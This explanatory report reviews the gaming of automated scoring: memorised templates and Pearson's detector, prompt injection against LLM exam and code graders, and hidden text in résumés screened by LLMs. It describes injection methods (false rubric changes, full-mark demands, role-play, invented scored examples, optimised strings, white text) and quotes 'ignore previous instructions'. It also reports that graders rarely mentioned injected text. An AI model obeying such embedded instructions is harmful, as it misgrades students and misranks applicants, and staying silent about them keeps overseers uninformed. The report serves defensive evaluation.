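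A human rater can sometimes deal with a template by ignoring it. ETS trains its GRE raters to treat this kind of memorised framework, which it calls "shell text", neutrally and to look for original ideas beyond it. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018), as quoted in TOEFL Resources' *toefl gangnam style part four*, points out that e-rater had no such training and might be scoring essays with a lot of shell text too highly.

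### How Pearson's detector works

In 2022 Pearson added detectors for the essay and for two speaking tasks, Describe Image and Retell Lecture. Each detector gave a response a "gaming score" from 0 to 1, and responses that scored above a set threshold received zero marks. Samant and colleagues describe a version for essays, which they call AuDITR.

It starts with a library of known templates. Pearson's staff collect some from websites and social media, and software finds others by comparing large numbers of real responses and extracting the passages they share. Researchers then remove phrases that any essay might contain. Because candidates mix parts of different templates, the library stores the templates in short pieces, or sub-templates.

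The software compares each sequence of a few words in an essay with the library and with the question. It allows inexact matches by using Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. "Colosal upsurge" is one insertion away from "colossal upsurge", so a misspelled template can still match.

The software then counts the words that don't match. Take an invented essay of 250 words, in which 180 match the library, another 20 match the question and the remaining 50 match neither. The detector calculates six numbers from this:

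| Words in the essay that | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| don't match a template | 70 | 28% |
| don't match the question | 230 | 92% |
| match neither ("authentic" words) | 50 | 20% |

A random forest, the type of classifier ETS used against BABEL, turns these six numbers into the gaming score. The threshold in the published experiment was 0.8.

The detector counts the 50 words as authentic if they aren't in the library or the question. It doesn't check whether they are actually authentic or any good. Samant and colleagues chose this design because a fine-tuned language model would tend to learn the particular templates in its training data and miss others. With word counts, Pearson can add a new template to the library without retraining.

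### What the detector catches

For the experiment, experts sorted 319 real essays by whether they contained little or no templated text, some, or a significant amount. Only the last group counted as gaming. Samant and colleagues trained the forest on 213 of the essays and tested it on the other 106.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant templating, according to the experts | 32 | 23 | 55 |
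| Little, none or some | 0 | 51 | 51 |

The detector flagged 32 essays, and the experts judged all of them to be gaming, so its precision was 100%. It caught 32 of the 55 gaming essays, so its recall was 58.2%. In live use, the other 23 would have kept whatever marks the scoring engine gave them.

Pearson accepted this deliberately. The detector could reduce a score to zero without anyone reading the essay, so the company set it to avoid false accusations, even though this meant missing more templates. Some of the missed essays contained less template text than the ones it flagged, and the experts had been stricter than the detector. Others used templates that weren't in the library.

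The sample is small. With 55 gaming essays, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 71%. None of the 51 other essays set off the detector, but the false alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as about 6%, which would be serious in a test taken by many honest people.

Recall for all templated essays is probably lower than 58%, because that figure covers only the essays the experts identified as templated. If neither the experts nor the library recognised an essay's template, the essay appears in the table as correctly unflagged. The experts' judgements also varied. Pearson no longer has the agreement figures for these 319 essays, but in a separate exercise with 4,000 essays and a yes-or-no label, two raters agreed 77.25% of the time, a kappa of only 0.446 after correcting for chance.

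ETS made the opposite trade-off for speaking answers in its TOEFL test. *AutoSSD* (Fauss, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that transcribes the answers and compares them with one another, so it can find a shared template that isn't on any list. A person reviews every flagged pair before ETS takes action. Between November 2022 and March 2023, 29% to 64% of the flagged pairs led ETS to cancel all or part of a score, depending on the type of question and match. A precision of 29% would be indefensible if the software imposed the penalty itself, but here a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time. The number of templates the system missed is unknown because nobody reviewed the pairs it didn't flag.

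### The sixteen disputed essays

Pearson also checked its detectors against human judgement on a larger scale. Hughes and Clesham report that two raters independently judged 2,000 randomly selected essays and 1,000 spoken responses without seeing the gaming scores. The raters agreed on 1,530 essays (76.5%) and 823 spoken responses (82.3%). The detectors flagged 16 of the essays that both raters had passed, and none of the spoken responses that both had passed.

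Pearson's staff then reviewed the 16 essays. They found a significant amount of text from known templates in each and concluded that the detector had been right every time, which reduced false positives to zero.

This may well be correct. Raters do miss unfamiliar templates, and the reviewers could point to the matching text. But Pearson's raters are supposed to treat a response as gamed only if a significant proportion is memorised and the candidate's own words also fail to address the question adequately or show a good-faith attempt to answer it. The explanation for the 16 essays covers only the memorisation. Some of these candidates may have used a template and still answered the question, and both raters may have passed them for this reason.

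The analysis also leaves out the 470 essays and 177 spoken responses on which the raters disagreed. These are the borderline cases, where a detector is most likely to be unfair. Hughes and Clesham argue, reasonably, that nobody can classify these responses as right or wrong when experts differ, but the live system still has to decide on every response. They also don't report how many gamed responses the detectors missed, so the validation provides evidence about false accusations but no estimate of recall.

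A candidate who thinks a zero was unjustified can ask for a rescore, in which two people mark every extended response again. Pearson doesn't explain why a score has changed or stayed the same.

### Detection rises and then decays

After Pearson released the first version of AuDITR, the share of essays it flagged fell steadily. This could have been good news. The detection rate depends on two things:

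detection rate ≈ share of essays that are heavily templated × recall

Suppose 10% of essays are heavily templated and the detector catches 60% of them, so it flags 6% of all essays. If half of the candidates who use templates give them up, the flag rate falls to 5% × 60% = 3%. The dashboard would also show 3% if none of them gave up templates but enough switched to unfamiliar ones to halve the detector's recall (10% × 30%).

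Samant and colleagues suspected that candidates had switched to new templates. They checked recent responses and social media, and both supported the suspicion. Influencers and forum members were warning that the "algorithm had changed" and that Pearson had banned templates. Pearson added the new templates to its library and developed software to discover others automatically.

The detection rate jumped with the next release and then fell again as word got out, and the same happened with later releases. This is further evidence that candidates were still using templates, since an updated library would have found little if they had stopped. It isn't conclusive, because a new release can also be more sensitive in general. Pearson could distinguish between these explanations by running the old and new versions on the same batch of essays and having people read a random sample of the essays that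 neither version flagged. The routine check that Samant and colleagues describe covers only flagged essays, so it can reveal false alarms but not missed templates.

This is adversarial drift, in which candidates change their responses because of the scoring model or its defences. Ordinary data shift, such as a new group of candidates with different habits, could also lower a detection rate, but it wouldn't be expected to follow each release. Samant and colleagues compare the cycle to spam filtering, where senders change their messages once a filter starts to block them.

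Their chart covers several months, but Pearson removed the percentages and dates to protect proprietary information. Readers can see that detection rose and then declined, but not whether it fell from 20% of essays to 10% or from 2% to 1%, or how many weeks a new release stayed effective. Someone deciding whether to trust a PTE score would need both figures.

Samant and colleagues see one encouraging change. Online coaches increasingly tell candidates that a template alone won't earn a high score, and that they must write about the topic, fill the gaps with more than single words and avoid mistakes in what they add. A candidate who can do all that is demonstrating some English. But longer insertions also add authentic words, which should make the remaining template harder to detect.

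Some templates may never reach the library. TOEFL Resources' *more on templates and human raters* describes students who pay high fees to well-known tutors for personalised templates that nobody publishes or reuses. Searching the web won't find these, and neither will comparing responses if only one candidate uses each template.

### Human raters return

In 2024 Pearson put people back into the routine scoring of Describe Image and Retell Lecture. Until then, TOEFL Resources reports, human raters had seen only responses that the engine flagged as anomalous. The change began on 4 November 2024, according to *LATEST UPDATE*, a notice from the test-preparation agency Western Overseas.

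Under the new procedure, the engine and a human rater both score the content of each response, or how well it answers the question. If their scores differ at all, a senior rater decides. Hughes and Clesham explain that the first rater also sees a summary of the detector's result, which reports significant, some, or little to no evidence of gaming. The software can recognise templates the rater has never seen, and the rater can judge cases too uncertain for an automatic zero.

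Pearson tested the change on 998 field-test participants. Their speaking scores with and without the human content scores had a correlation of 0.95. Hughes and Clesham expect little change for honest candidates, or for heavy template users whom the detector already catches. They expect scores to change mainly for candidates in between.

The correlation is a weak test of that expectation. Suppose speaking scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the new procedure takes 20 points from 5% of candidates, spread evenly across the score range. The correlation between old and new scores would still be about 0.96, and it wouldn't change if everybody lost 10 points. Other speaking tasks, such as reading a text aloud, contributed the same marks to both sets of scores, which also raises the correlation. The raters in the field test couldn't see the detector's results, so Pearson hadn't tested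 the combination of rater and detector it was about to introduce.

Pearson extended human scoring the following year, announcing changes from 7 August that would combine AI with human experts "to better detect copied or unoriginal responses" (Pearson, 2025). Pearson's *PTE changes 2025* confirms that people now check content on seven of the test's 22 question types, including the essay, and that if the first person disagrees with the engine, a second decides. By Pearson's published weightings, those seven types account for just over half of the overall score. Only the machine scores pronunciation and fluency. According to Pearson's *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide*, experts also review the essay's structure and range of language, two qualities that a good template is designed to imitate.

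Neither the announcement nor the question-and-answer page gives figures on how often the human check changes a score. Pearson tells candidates that the human expert sees only their response. This may just mean that the rater doesn't know who the candidate is, but it could also mean that raters no longer see the detector's results and have to recognise templates from memory again. If raters do still see the results, an essay that uses a template missing from the library will probably reach them labelled "Little to no evidence of gaming".

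## Instructions to the grader hidden in exam answers

When a prompted large language model scores an exam, a candidate can include text in the answer to steer it, such as a sentence telling it to give full marks. This is called prompt injection. Unlike a memorised template, the injected text doesn't have to look like an answer. A regression on text features isn't vulnerable to this, because it would count the sentence as a few more words.

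### How an answer becomes an instruction

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) describes the prompt used to grade trial exam essays by Estonian pupils. The prompt begins with an instruction to grade a ninth-grader's essay. It then gives the writing task, the one criterion to be graded, and a description of what earns each score from 3 down to 0, followed by the essay itself.

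A person can see where the rubric ends and the essay begins, but the model receives both as a single sequence of words and word fragments. The prompt marks the boundary with quotation marks and a line announcing the essay, but these are also text, and a pupil can write the same things in an answer. Developers train these models to follow instructions, and nothing in the sequence guarantees that a model will ignore instructions written by the pupil.

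In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) measured attention in one small model, Qwen3-4B. Attention weights determine how much each part of the text contributes to what the model writes next. After they inserted an instruction into an answer, attention to the rubric fell slightly, and the inserted text received more attention than the rubric. Attention is only a rough guide to what causes an output, but one would expect this pattern if the model had started to follow the inserted instruction instead of the rubric.

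### What the text targets and what the attacker needs

Li and colleagues wrote five short texts by hand, each aimed at a different part of the grading process:

- the rubric, by claiming that the marking criteria have changed;
- the reference answer, by claiming that anything now counts as correct;
- the question, by replacing it with a trivial one and answering that;
- the score, by simply demanding full marks;
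- the grader's role, by casting the model as a lenient teacher.

None of these texts mentions the subject of the exam, so a student could add the same one to any answer without knowing the question in advance. Other methods require more:

| The attacker needs | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Only the answer box | Adds a general instruction written by hand |
| A collection of sample answers | Adds many invented examples of answers that received full marks |
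| Scores for practice answers | Has a second language model revise the instruction after each round of scores |
| The scoring model's internal parameters | Calculates a string of characters that makes the desired mark more likely |
| Control of the grading prompt | Changes the examiners' own instructions |

These examples exploit the legitimate practice of including a few scored answers in the grading prompt. Li and colleagues added 32 invented examples, each with a question, an answer and a reason for awarding full marks. In one, the answer was blank, but the reason given for full marks was its technical details.

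*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) separates attacks by the author of the submitted text from attacks on the grading prompt. A student can normally carry out only the first kind, so some of the experiments are of limited use to an exam board.

### How often it works

Li and colleagues used 30 questions on artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. Five language models graded every answer with and without added instructions to the grader. Across all models, subjects and methods, the instructions raised the mark 56.9% of the time.

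Results varied widely between models around that average. The handwritten instructions raised every mark given by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, they raised 84% to 91% of marks, depending on the subject, and the average gain ranged from 20% to 76% of the scale. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, they succeeded at most 9% of the time.

An instruction refined by a second language model lowered the marks Claude gave chemistry answers by an average of 7.5% of the scale. But the 32 invented examples raised Claude's marks between 20% and 72% of the time. Those examples contain no command to disregard the rubric, which may be why Claude responded to them even though it resists commands.

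Counting any rise as a success overstates how often the attack works. The models ran at their default settings, which leave some randomness in the scores, so a few marks would have gone up anyway. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by grading each answer five times and averaging the results. The average gains are better evidence than the success rates, because random rises and falls tend to cancel out.

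*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, tested larger models and found much less cause for concern. It used 72 student papers and 72 much longer research papers in roughly 40,000 grading trials. The rubric had five criteria worth 10 points in total. The added text was either one sentence or a long, forceful paragraph, placed at the beginning, middle or end of each paper being graded.

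The hidden instructions hardly changed the scores given by Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro was mostly resistant, but a long paragraph at the beginning or in the middle of a research paper raised its scores by more than 10 percentage points. Scores from these three models rose by 2.6 points on average, while scores from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, rose by nearly 20.

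These results are consistent with those of Li and colleagues, because the most vulnerable models in that study were smaller and cheaper than the ones that resisted hidden instructions at Wharton. An exam board with a million answers to grade has a strong reason to choose a cheap model.

The resisting models almost never reported the attempt. In the trials with the three larger model families, the grading output mentioned the inserted text only 1.4% of the time, and only 0.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The long paragraph ended with a request not to mention it, which may explain some of the silence but not all of it, because the models commented on the single sentence in only 2.3% of trials. An examiner who reads the model's reports would therefore learn almost nothing about how many students had tried. Wanjura and colleagues advise having a language model review the transcripts for high-stakes work.

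### Comments in computer code

Programming assignments give students more places to put such text. Students can put instructions in comments, variable names, or a branch whose condition is always false without changing how the program runs, but a language model grading the code still reads them.

In *The Compliance Paradox*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested 17 attack strategies on nine models, using student programs in C, C++, Java and Python. Each model first graded the original program out of 100. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the added text raised that grade by more than 15 marks.

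The most effective strategy gave the model a new role:

| Model | Programs gaining more than 15 marks |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 71.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 32.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 29.5% |

Most strategies were far less successful. The average success rate against DeepSeek across all strategies was about 36%. Against GPT-5, the success rate was 91.0% for C++ programs and 62.1% for Python programs. Sahoo and colleagues suggest the rate was higher for C++ because its programs have more text in which to hide an instruction, though they did not test this separately.

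The paper's title refers to its main explanation, that training a model to follow instructions makes it a worse judge, so more capable models should be easier to manipulate. The table barely supports this. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models, was the most vulnerable, while GPT-OSS 120B, one of the larger ones, was among the most resistant. The nine models also differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of one kind of training.

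A second measure, the severity index, triples any gain that lifts a program over the pass mark of 50, caps the result at 100, and averages over all programs. The index was 51.0 for DeepSeek and 28.3 for GPT-5, but only 0.6 for GPT-5 mini. The last figure is puzzling, because if 29.5% of programs gained more than 15 marks, those gains alone should push the average above 4. Either the same text lowered many other students' marks, which would make using it a gamble, or the index was not calculated as described.

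Sahoo and colleagues did not run the programs. In many courses, automatic tests run the code before any language model receives it, so a student whose program fails those tests would gain less from a flattering comment.

Resistance in one task does not reliably predict resistance in another. GPT-5 mini was the hardest model to manipulate here, yet the handwritten instructions of Li and colleagues raised 77% of its marks on average. The two definitions of success explain only part of that gap. Manipulation succeeded against GPT-5 in most of the programming trials, but in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), an experiment on reviews of scientific papers, the GPT-5 family was much more resistant than several others. The wording of the inserted text had the largest effect in that experiment, so a model that resists five known texts may still respond to a sixth.

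### Changing marks while accuracy stays normal

In *GradingAttack*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attack could change chosen marks without disturbing the grader's overall accuracy, a property they call camouflage.

Suppose a model marks 1,000 short answers as correct or incorrect and gets 850 right, an accuracy of 85%. An attack then changes the marks on ten wrong answers from "incorrect" to "correct". Accuracy falls to 84%, which looks like ordinary variation. If the attack also reverses ten marks that the model had got wrong, accuracy returns to 85%. An operator who watches only overall accuracy would not notice that twenty marks had changed.

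*GradingAttack* combines success and concealment in one number. With the settings used in the paper, the formula comes to:

camouflage score = √(success rate) × 1 ÷ [π × √(r × (1 − r))]

Here r is accuracy after the attack divided by accuracy before it, capped at 0.99. An attack that works 25% of the time and leaves accuracy almost unchanged (r = 0.99) gets a score of 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6. One that works every time but halves accuracy gets only 1 × 0.64 = 0.64.

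The formula gives the same camouflage score for r = 0.01 as for r = 0.99, so an attack that destroyed the grader's accuracy would count as perfectly hidden. The score is hard to interpret unless the change in accuracy appears beside it.

The team tested seven fairly small open models on five sets of questions, mostly in mathematics. One method added role-play text. The other used the model's internal parameters to calculate a string of 20 tokens (words or word fragments) in up to 500 rounds of adjustment. Role-play produced the desired mark in 38% to 49% of cases on average, depending on the question set, and the calculated string did so in 15% to 28%. The string had the higher camouflage score on all five sets, partly because it changed fewer marks and so disturbed accuracy less.

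Reversing marks in both directions made the attack more successful and better hidden. But a student wants a higher mark and can't edit other people's answers. The method would be much more useful to someone who controls the grading prompt, such as an insider or an intruder.

A student's attack can be hidden without any such planning. *SteadyEval* (Anghel, Craciun and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Mistral 7B, on 428 real exam answers in machine learning and computer networking. Instructions added to the answers raised scores by an average of 1.23 points on a scale from 1 to 10, but the average error against human marks fell from 2.67 points to 2.14. The model had been too harsh on many answers, so inflating its scores brought them closer to the human ones, and a check of accuracy alone would have shown an improvement.

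### What a student in an exam could do

Li and colleagues criticise *GradingAttack* for measuring success by the loss of accuracy, when a student wants a higher mark. This isn't quite fair, because the paper also counts how often the model gave the mark the attacker wanted, and it treats unchanged accuracy as an advantage. But they are right that lowering accuracy and raising a mark are different aims. An attack that made good answers fail would lower accuracy without helping a student, and in the *SteadyEval* exams students gained marks as accuracy improved.

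The position of the text is a more serious problem, because the main role-play results in *GradingAttack* come from adding text to the grading prompt as a whole. On one set of mathematics questions, text at the very end of the prompt succeeded 49% of the time. Text directly before the student's answer, directly after it, or on both sides succeeded between 15% and 30% of the time. Those lower figures are closer to what a candidate could achieve, unless the examiners put the answer last in the prompt, as the Estonian prompt does. Also, in four of the five question sets, 42 language models wrote the "student" answers.

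Few students in an exam can calculate a string from the scoring model's parameters, or even find out which model it is. They also can't experiment, as pupils could on Edgenuity.

Practice may help an attacker less than expected, even on a platform that returns marks at once. Li and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise its instruction to the grader, using the scores of 20 practice answers. The resulting instructions worked less well and less consistently than those written by people. An attacker can see from a score that an attempt failed, but not why. Condor and Pardos's agent learned from much more precise feedback.

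The realistic threat in an exam is a short, general instruction that a student has memorised or found online. Using one takes no skill, and it was one of the most effective methods against several models. The 32 invented examples would be far too long for most answer boxes, and a word limit would stop them, but a student could paste them into homework.

A typed instruction also leaves evidence, because any human scorer who read it, for instance during Texas's random checks, would recognise it immediately. A student who uploads a document can hide text more easily, but this matters more for job applications than for exams. In all of these experiments the researchers inserted the text themselves, so the results estimate what would happen if students tried it, but not how many do.

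### Hardened prompts and filters

The easiest defence is to add a warning to the grading prompt. Li and colleagues tested three warnings and a combination of them. The first, placed before the answer, was an instruction to treat everything inside the marked boundaries as untrusted. The second, placed after the answer, was a list of common tricks to disregard. The third, placed at the end, was a reminder that only the official rubric counted. These warnings changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1%.

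They also tested PIGuard, a separate model that looks for injected instructions before grading begins. The table gives the share of attacks that still raised the mark, averaged over the four sets of questions.

| Model | Handwritten instruction, no defence | Handwritten, with warning | Handwritten, with PIGuard | Invented examples, with warning | Invented examples, with PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
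| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77% | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

The warning takes almost no effort to add and is worth including, but a programme can't rely on it. With Llama, it hardly changed the effect of the handwritten instructions. Its position may matter: in Qwen3-4B, the version placed before the answer reduced attention to the injected text by 54.5%, compared with 28% and 32% for the two placed later.

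The filter did much better, although the comparison favours it because Li and colleagues assumed that every answer PIGuard caught would receive its score without the injected text. In practice, somebody has to remove the text or grade the answer by hand.

PIGuard caught 94% of the handwritten instructions overall, but only about three-quarters of those in essays, and it caught 78% of the invented examples. Another filter, OSS-Guard, caught 96% of the handwritten instructions but only 3% of the invented examples. As with Pearson's template library, a detector can perform well on familiar material and miss nearly everything else.

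PIGuard's results for the handwritten instructions imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.4% of honest answers. Injected answers may be rare, so even this low rate could produce more false flags than correct ones. If ten answers in 10,000 contain an instruction, the filter would catch about nine and flag about 40 honest ones. A programme that gave every flagged answer a zero would mostly punish students who had done nothing wrong. Sending the roughly 50 flagged answers to a human scorer instead would cost very little.

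### Cleaning the answer before grading

A filter can also try to remove the hidden instructions and let the rest of the answer through. Anghel and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Mistral 7B to do this and passed the cleaned answers to the original Mistral grader.

The average rise caused by the attacks fell from 1.23 points to −0.05, which looks like a complete cure. It isn't, because large gains and losses cancelled out. With the filter in place, a quarter of the attacked answers still scored at least 3 points more than their clean versions, and another quarter scored at least 2.5 points less. The share of attacks that gained two points or more fell by much less than the average:

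| Type of inserted text | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| False change to the rubric | 53.9% | 27.0% |
| Instruction hidden in a comment | 44.2% | 31.1% |
| Direct demand for full marks | 41.5% | 35.9% |
| Role-play | 33.2% | 34.7% |

The test was also easy. The filter had trained on answers from the same two exams with the same four types of attack, and there was no separate test set. In both training and testing, three of the four types appeared between markers that labelled them as attacks, and real students would not add such markers.

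On answers with no inserted text, the filter raised the average error against human marks from 2.67 to 2.91 points out of ten. Even the lower figure is too large for an exam. The error fell from 2.81 to 2.25 in machine learning but rose from 2.59 to 3.27 in networking. Anghel and colleagues explain that networking answers are often terse and earn credit for exact protocol names or commands, which the filter sometimes shortened or rephrased. They also warn that the filter could remove legitimate remarks that resemble instructions when students write informally or in a second language.

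### Better models and independent evidence

Choosing a more resistant model avoids interfering with honest answers. Based on the Wharton results, replacing GPT-4o mini with Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would remove nearly all of the gain from simple instructions. However, Wanjura and colleagues did not compare the models' scores with human ones, so an exam board would need to test separately whether the resistant models also grade honest papers well.

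Several models can also grade the same answer together. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a committee of five to seven different models reduced the success rate of attacks by 47 to 55 percentage points. The baseline was Gemma 3 4B, the most vulnerable open model in the experiment, grading alone. Replacing Gemma with one better model might achieve much of that improvement at a fraction of the cost.

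For programming assignments, Sahoo and colleagues recommend running simple automatic tests on each program and flagging any submission where the language model's grade is much higher than the test results justify. Inserted text cannot influence these tests. They did not try this check, and it would work only where a program can pass or fail. Essays have no equivalent test, so an essay with a suspicious score still needs a human reader.

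## Hidden text and self-promotion in job applications

Job applicants upload a file and control its fonts, colours and layout, whereas most exam candidates type into a box. Applicants can therefore easily include text that the screening software receives but a recruiter never sees.

### From the résumé file to the score

A PDF stores the characters of a résumé along with directions for drawing them, such as position, size and colour. Screening software usually starts by extracting the text, which keeps the characters but drops the colour. White text on a white background is invisible on the page, but after extraction it looks just like the rest of the résumé.

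Many systems then sort the text into fields, such as skills, past jobs and degrees, and compare these with the job's requirements. A large language model may also receive the text and the job description and return a score, a ranking or a recommendation. A recruiter with hundreds of applications may open only the ones near the top.

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways to hide text in a PDF. An applicant can match the text's colour to the background, shrink it to about one point, place it off the page or behind something else, or put it in a layer that viewers don't display. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) adds hiding places in web-format résumés, such as comments in the page's code.

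Some hidden text gives the language model instructions, as in the exam experiments, while some adds content, such as skills the applicant may not have. Added content can also work on older software, because a keyword-matching program counts a hidden "Python" the same as a visible one. The Star (2025) reported that job seekers were filling résumés with invisible keywords before they began hiding instructions for chatbots, and Fortune (2024) described the "white font" trick as an old loophole that applicants were reviving for AI screening.

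### What 196,682 résumés contained

Zhang and colleagues, from several universities and the recruiting software company hireEZ, searched two sets of real résumés for both kinds of hidden text. They count both as prompt injection.

| | hireEZ's matching product | Employers' applicant tracking systems |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to November 2025 | July 2019 to December 2025 |
| Résumés | 83,277 | 113,405 |
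| Flagged for hidden text | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
| Flagged résumés with hidden skills, experience or similar | 90.5% | 95.7% |
| Flagged résumés with hidden instructions | 9.5% | 4.3% |

The flagged résumés total 2,030, or about 1%. Only about 140 of them contained an instruction, or one in 1,400 of all résumés. Duke University's own account of the research, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), puts the share with hidden instructions at 1% or more, which overstates it more than tenfold.

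Lists of skills were the most common hidden content. Other applicants hid work experience, certificates, or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hiding skills is a sensible choice, because software that sorts a résumé into fields will probably discard a hidden phrase such as "Hire Me" but put a hidden skill in the skills field.

The instructions were simple. About 60% combined several tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and then to recommend the applicant. The researchers found none of the calculated strings of characters used in laboratory attacks.

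### Two detectors and their errors

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that look for a difference between the page and the extracted text.

The Hybrid Cascade Detector first applies four rules, which flag text smaller than 4 points, text nearly the same colour as the background, areas of text with almost no variation in brightness, and text that leaves hardly any ink on the page. About 2% of résumés trigger a rule. GPT-5 then receives only the flagged excerpts and classifies each as an attempt at manipulation or an accident, such as a fragment of a watermark.

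The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer uses GPT-5 to compare the full extracted text with images of the pages and identify any text missing from the images. It takes about 25 seconds and costs about 1.3 cents per résumé, compared with 1.35 seconds and 0.01 cents for the other detector.

Both detectors produced a result for 62,029 résumés from the matching product. Most of the failures were very long résumés that exceeded the time limit. The researchers then checked samples by hand:

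| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Hybrid Cascade Detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Visual Discrepancy Analyzer only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The Hybrid Cascade Detector flagged 793 résumés, of which an estimated 517 + 0.60 × 276 = 683 were genuine cases, so its precision was 86.1%. The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer flagged 602, of which 517 + 41 = 558 were genuine, so its precision was 92.7%. Its false alarms were often hallucinations in which GPT-5 reported that visible text was hidden.

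The team used the cheaper detector for the full count and calls the 1% a conservative lower bound, because some hidden text must have escaped. But about one flag in seven was wrong. If the same share was wrong in both sets of résumés, about 1,750 of the 2,030 flags were real cases, which lowers the rate to 0.9%. The true rate could also be much higher. A check of 100 unflagged résumés found no hidden text, but up to 3% of all unflagged résumés could still contain it. That would be about 1,800 missed cases among the 61,151, more than twice as many as the two detectors found together.

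Three general-purpose detectors of prompt injection did far worse on a test set of 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text:

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 5% | 45.5% |
| PromptArmor | 7% | 58.3% |
| DataSentinel | 87% | 0.9% |

DataSentinel found most of the cases only by flagging nearly every résumé in the set. PromptGuard and PromptArmor look for commands such as "ignore previous instructions", but a hidden line reading "Build Tools: Ant, Maven, Gradle" contains no command, and a software engineer might well put the same words on the visible page. Detecting that the words were hidden requires checking the page itself, and all three tools work on extracted text.

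The test shows that the general detectors are close to useless for this task. It can't show how much better the new detectors are, because both had already found all 100 test cases.

### The rise in 2024 and the later fall

In the longer dataset, the flagged share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, then fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. In the matching product, the share fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. The estimated number of such résumés in the matching product kept growing, because applications grew faster than the share fell.

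Zhang and colleagues think that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. The same detector processed every year's résumés, so a change in the software can't explain the fall. But applicants may have started hiding text in places that the detector's rules miss. The 2019 rate was already at least half the 2024 rate, and hardly any employer can have been using a language model to screen résumés in 2019.

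Other estimates are much higher. ManpowerGroup, an American staffing firm, says it finds hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scans with AI, according to The Star. The hiring platform Greenhouse put the figure at 1% of applications, The Independent reported. But in Greenhouse's survey of American job seekers, 41% admitted to using hidden text or prompt injection (Fortune, 2025). The survey counts anyone who has tried it once, even if their other applications were clean, and some respondents may have understood the question loosely. ManpowerGroup may also count hidden text that hireEZ's second stage would dismiss as accidental. The hireEZ figure is the best documented, but it comes from one vendor, which now uses both detectors in its products and can't release the résumés.

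The hireEZ data also contain no hiring decisions, so we don't know whether any of the 2,030 résumés led to an interview. The researchers chose not to test attacks on live systems. Recruiters quoted in Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* say that hidden prompts don't influence the software or the people using it. But recruiters can only judge the attempts they notice, and experiments suggest that some that go unnoticed would work.

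### When several applicants do it

Employers compare applicants with one another, so the value of a trick depends on how many others are using it. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two language models rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. They added a sentence to some of the résumés that contained no new qualification. It was either self-praise ("This is an exceptionally well-qualified candidate.") or an instruction to classify the candidate as superior to all other applicants. The models received plain text, so the results apply whether or not a recruiter could see the sentence.

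In one pool, all ten applicants had five years of experience. In the other, five applicants had five years of experience and five had ten. The table shows how many places a résumé rose on average when only that résumé had the added sentence.

| Model and sentence | All equal | Mixed pool, 5 years' experience | Mixed pool, 10 years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, self-praise | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
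| DeepSeek-V3.2, instruction | 4.1 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, self-praise | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, instruction | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

Self-praise helped most when the applicants were equal. An average applicant among ten starts at rank 5.5 and can rise at most 4.5 places. With DeepSeek, the self-praising résumé rose 4.2 places, which means the model ranked it at or near the top almost every time. Self-praise mostly did not affect GPT-4o mini's rankings, but that model often followed the instruction.

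Baxi and colleagues conclude that differences in quality limit manipulation on average, though a weaker applicant can occasionally overtake a stronger one. That is fair for self-praise, but it understates the effect of the instruction on DeepSeek. If the model otherwise ranks by experience, the five weaker applicants start at an average rank of 8. A gain of 6.5 places moves one of them to about 1.5, ahead of nearly every applicant with twice the experience.

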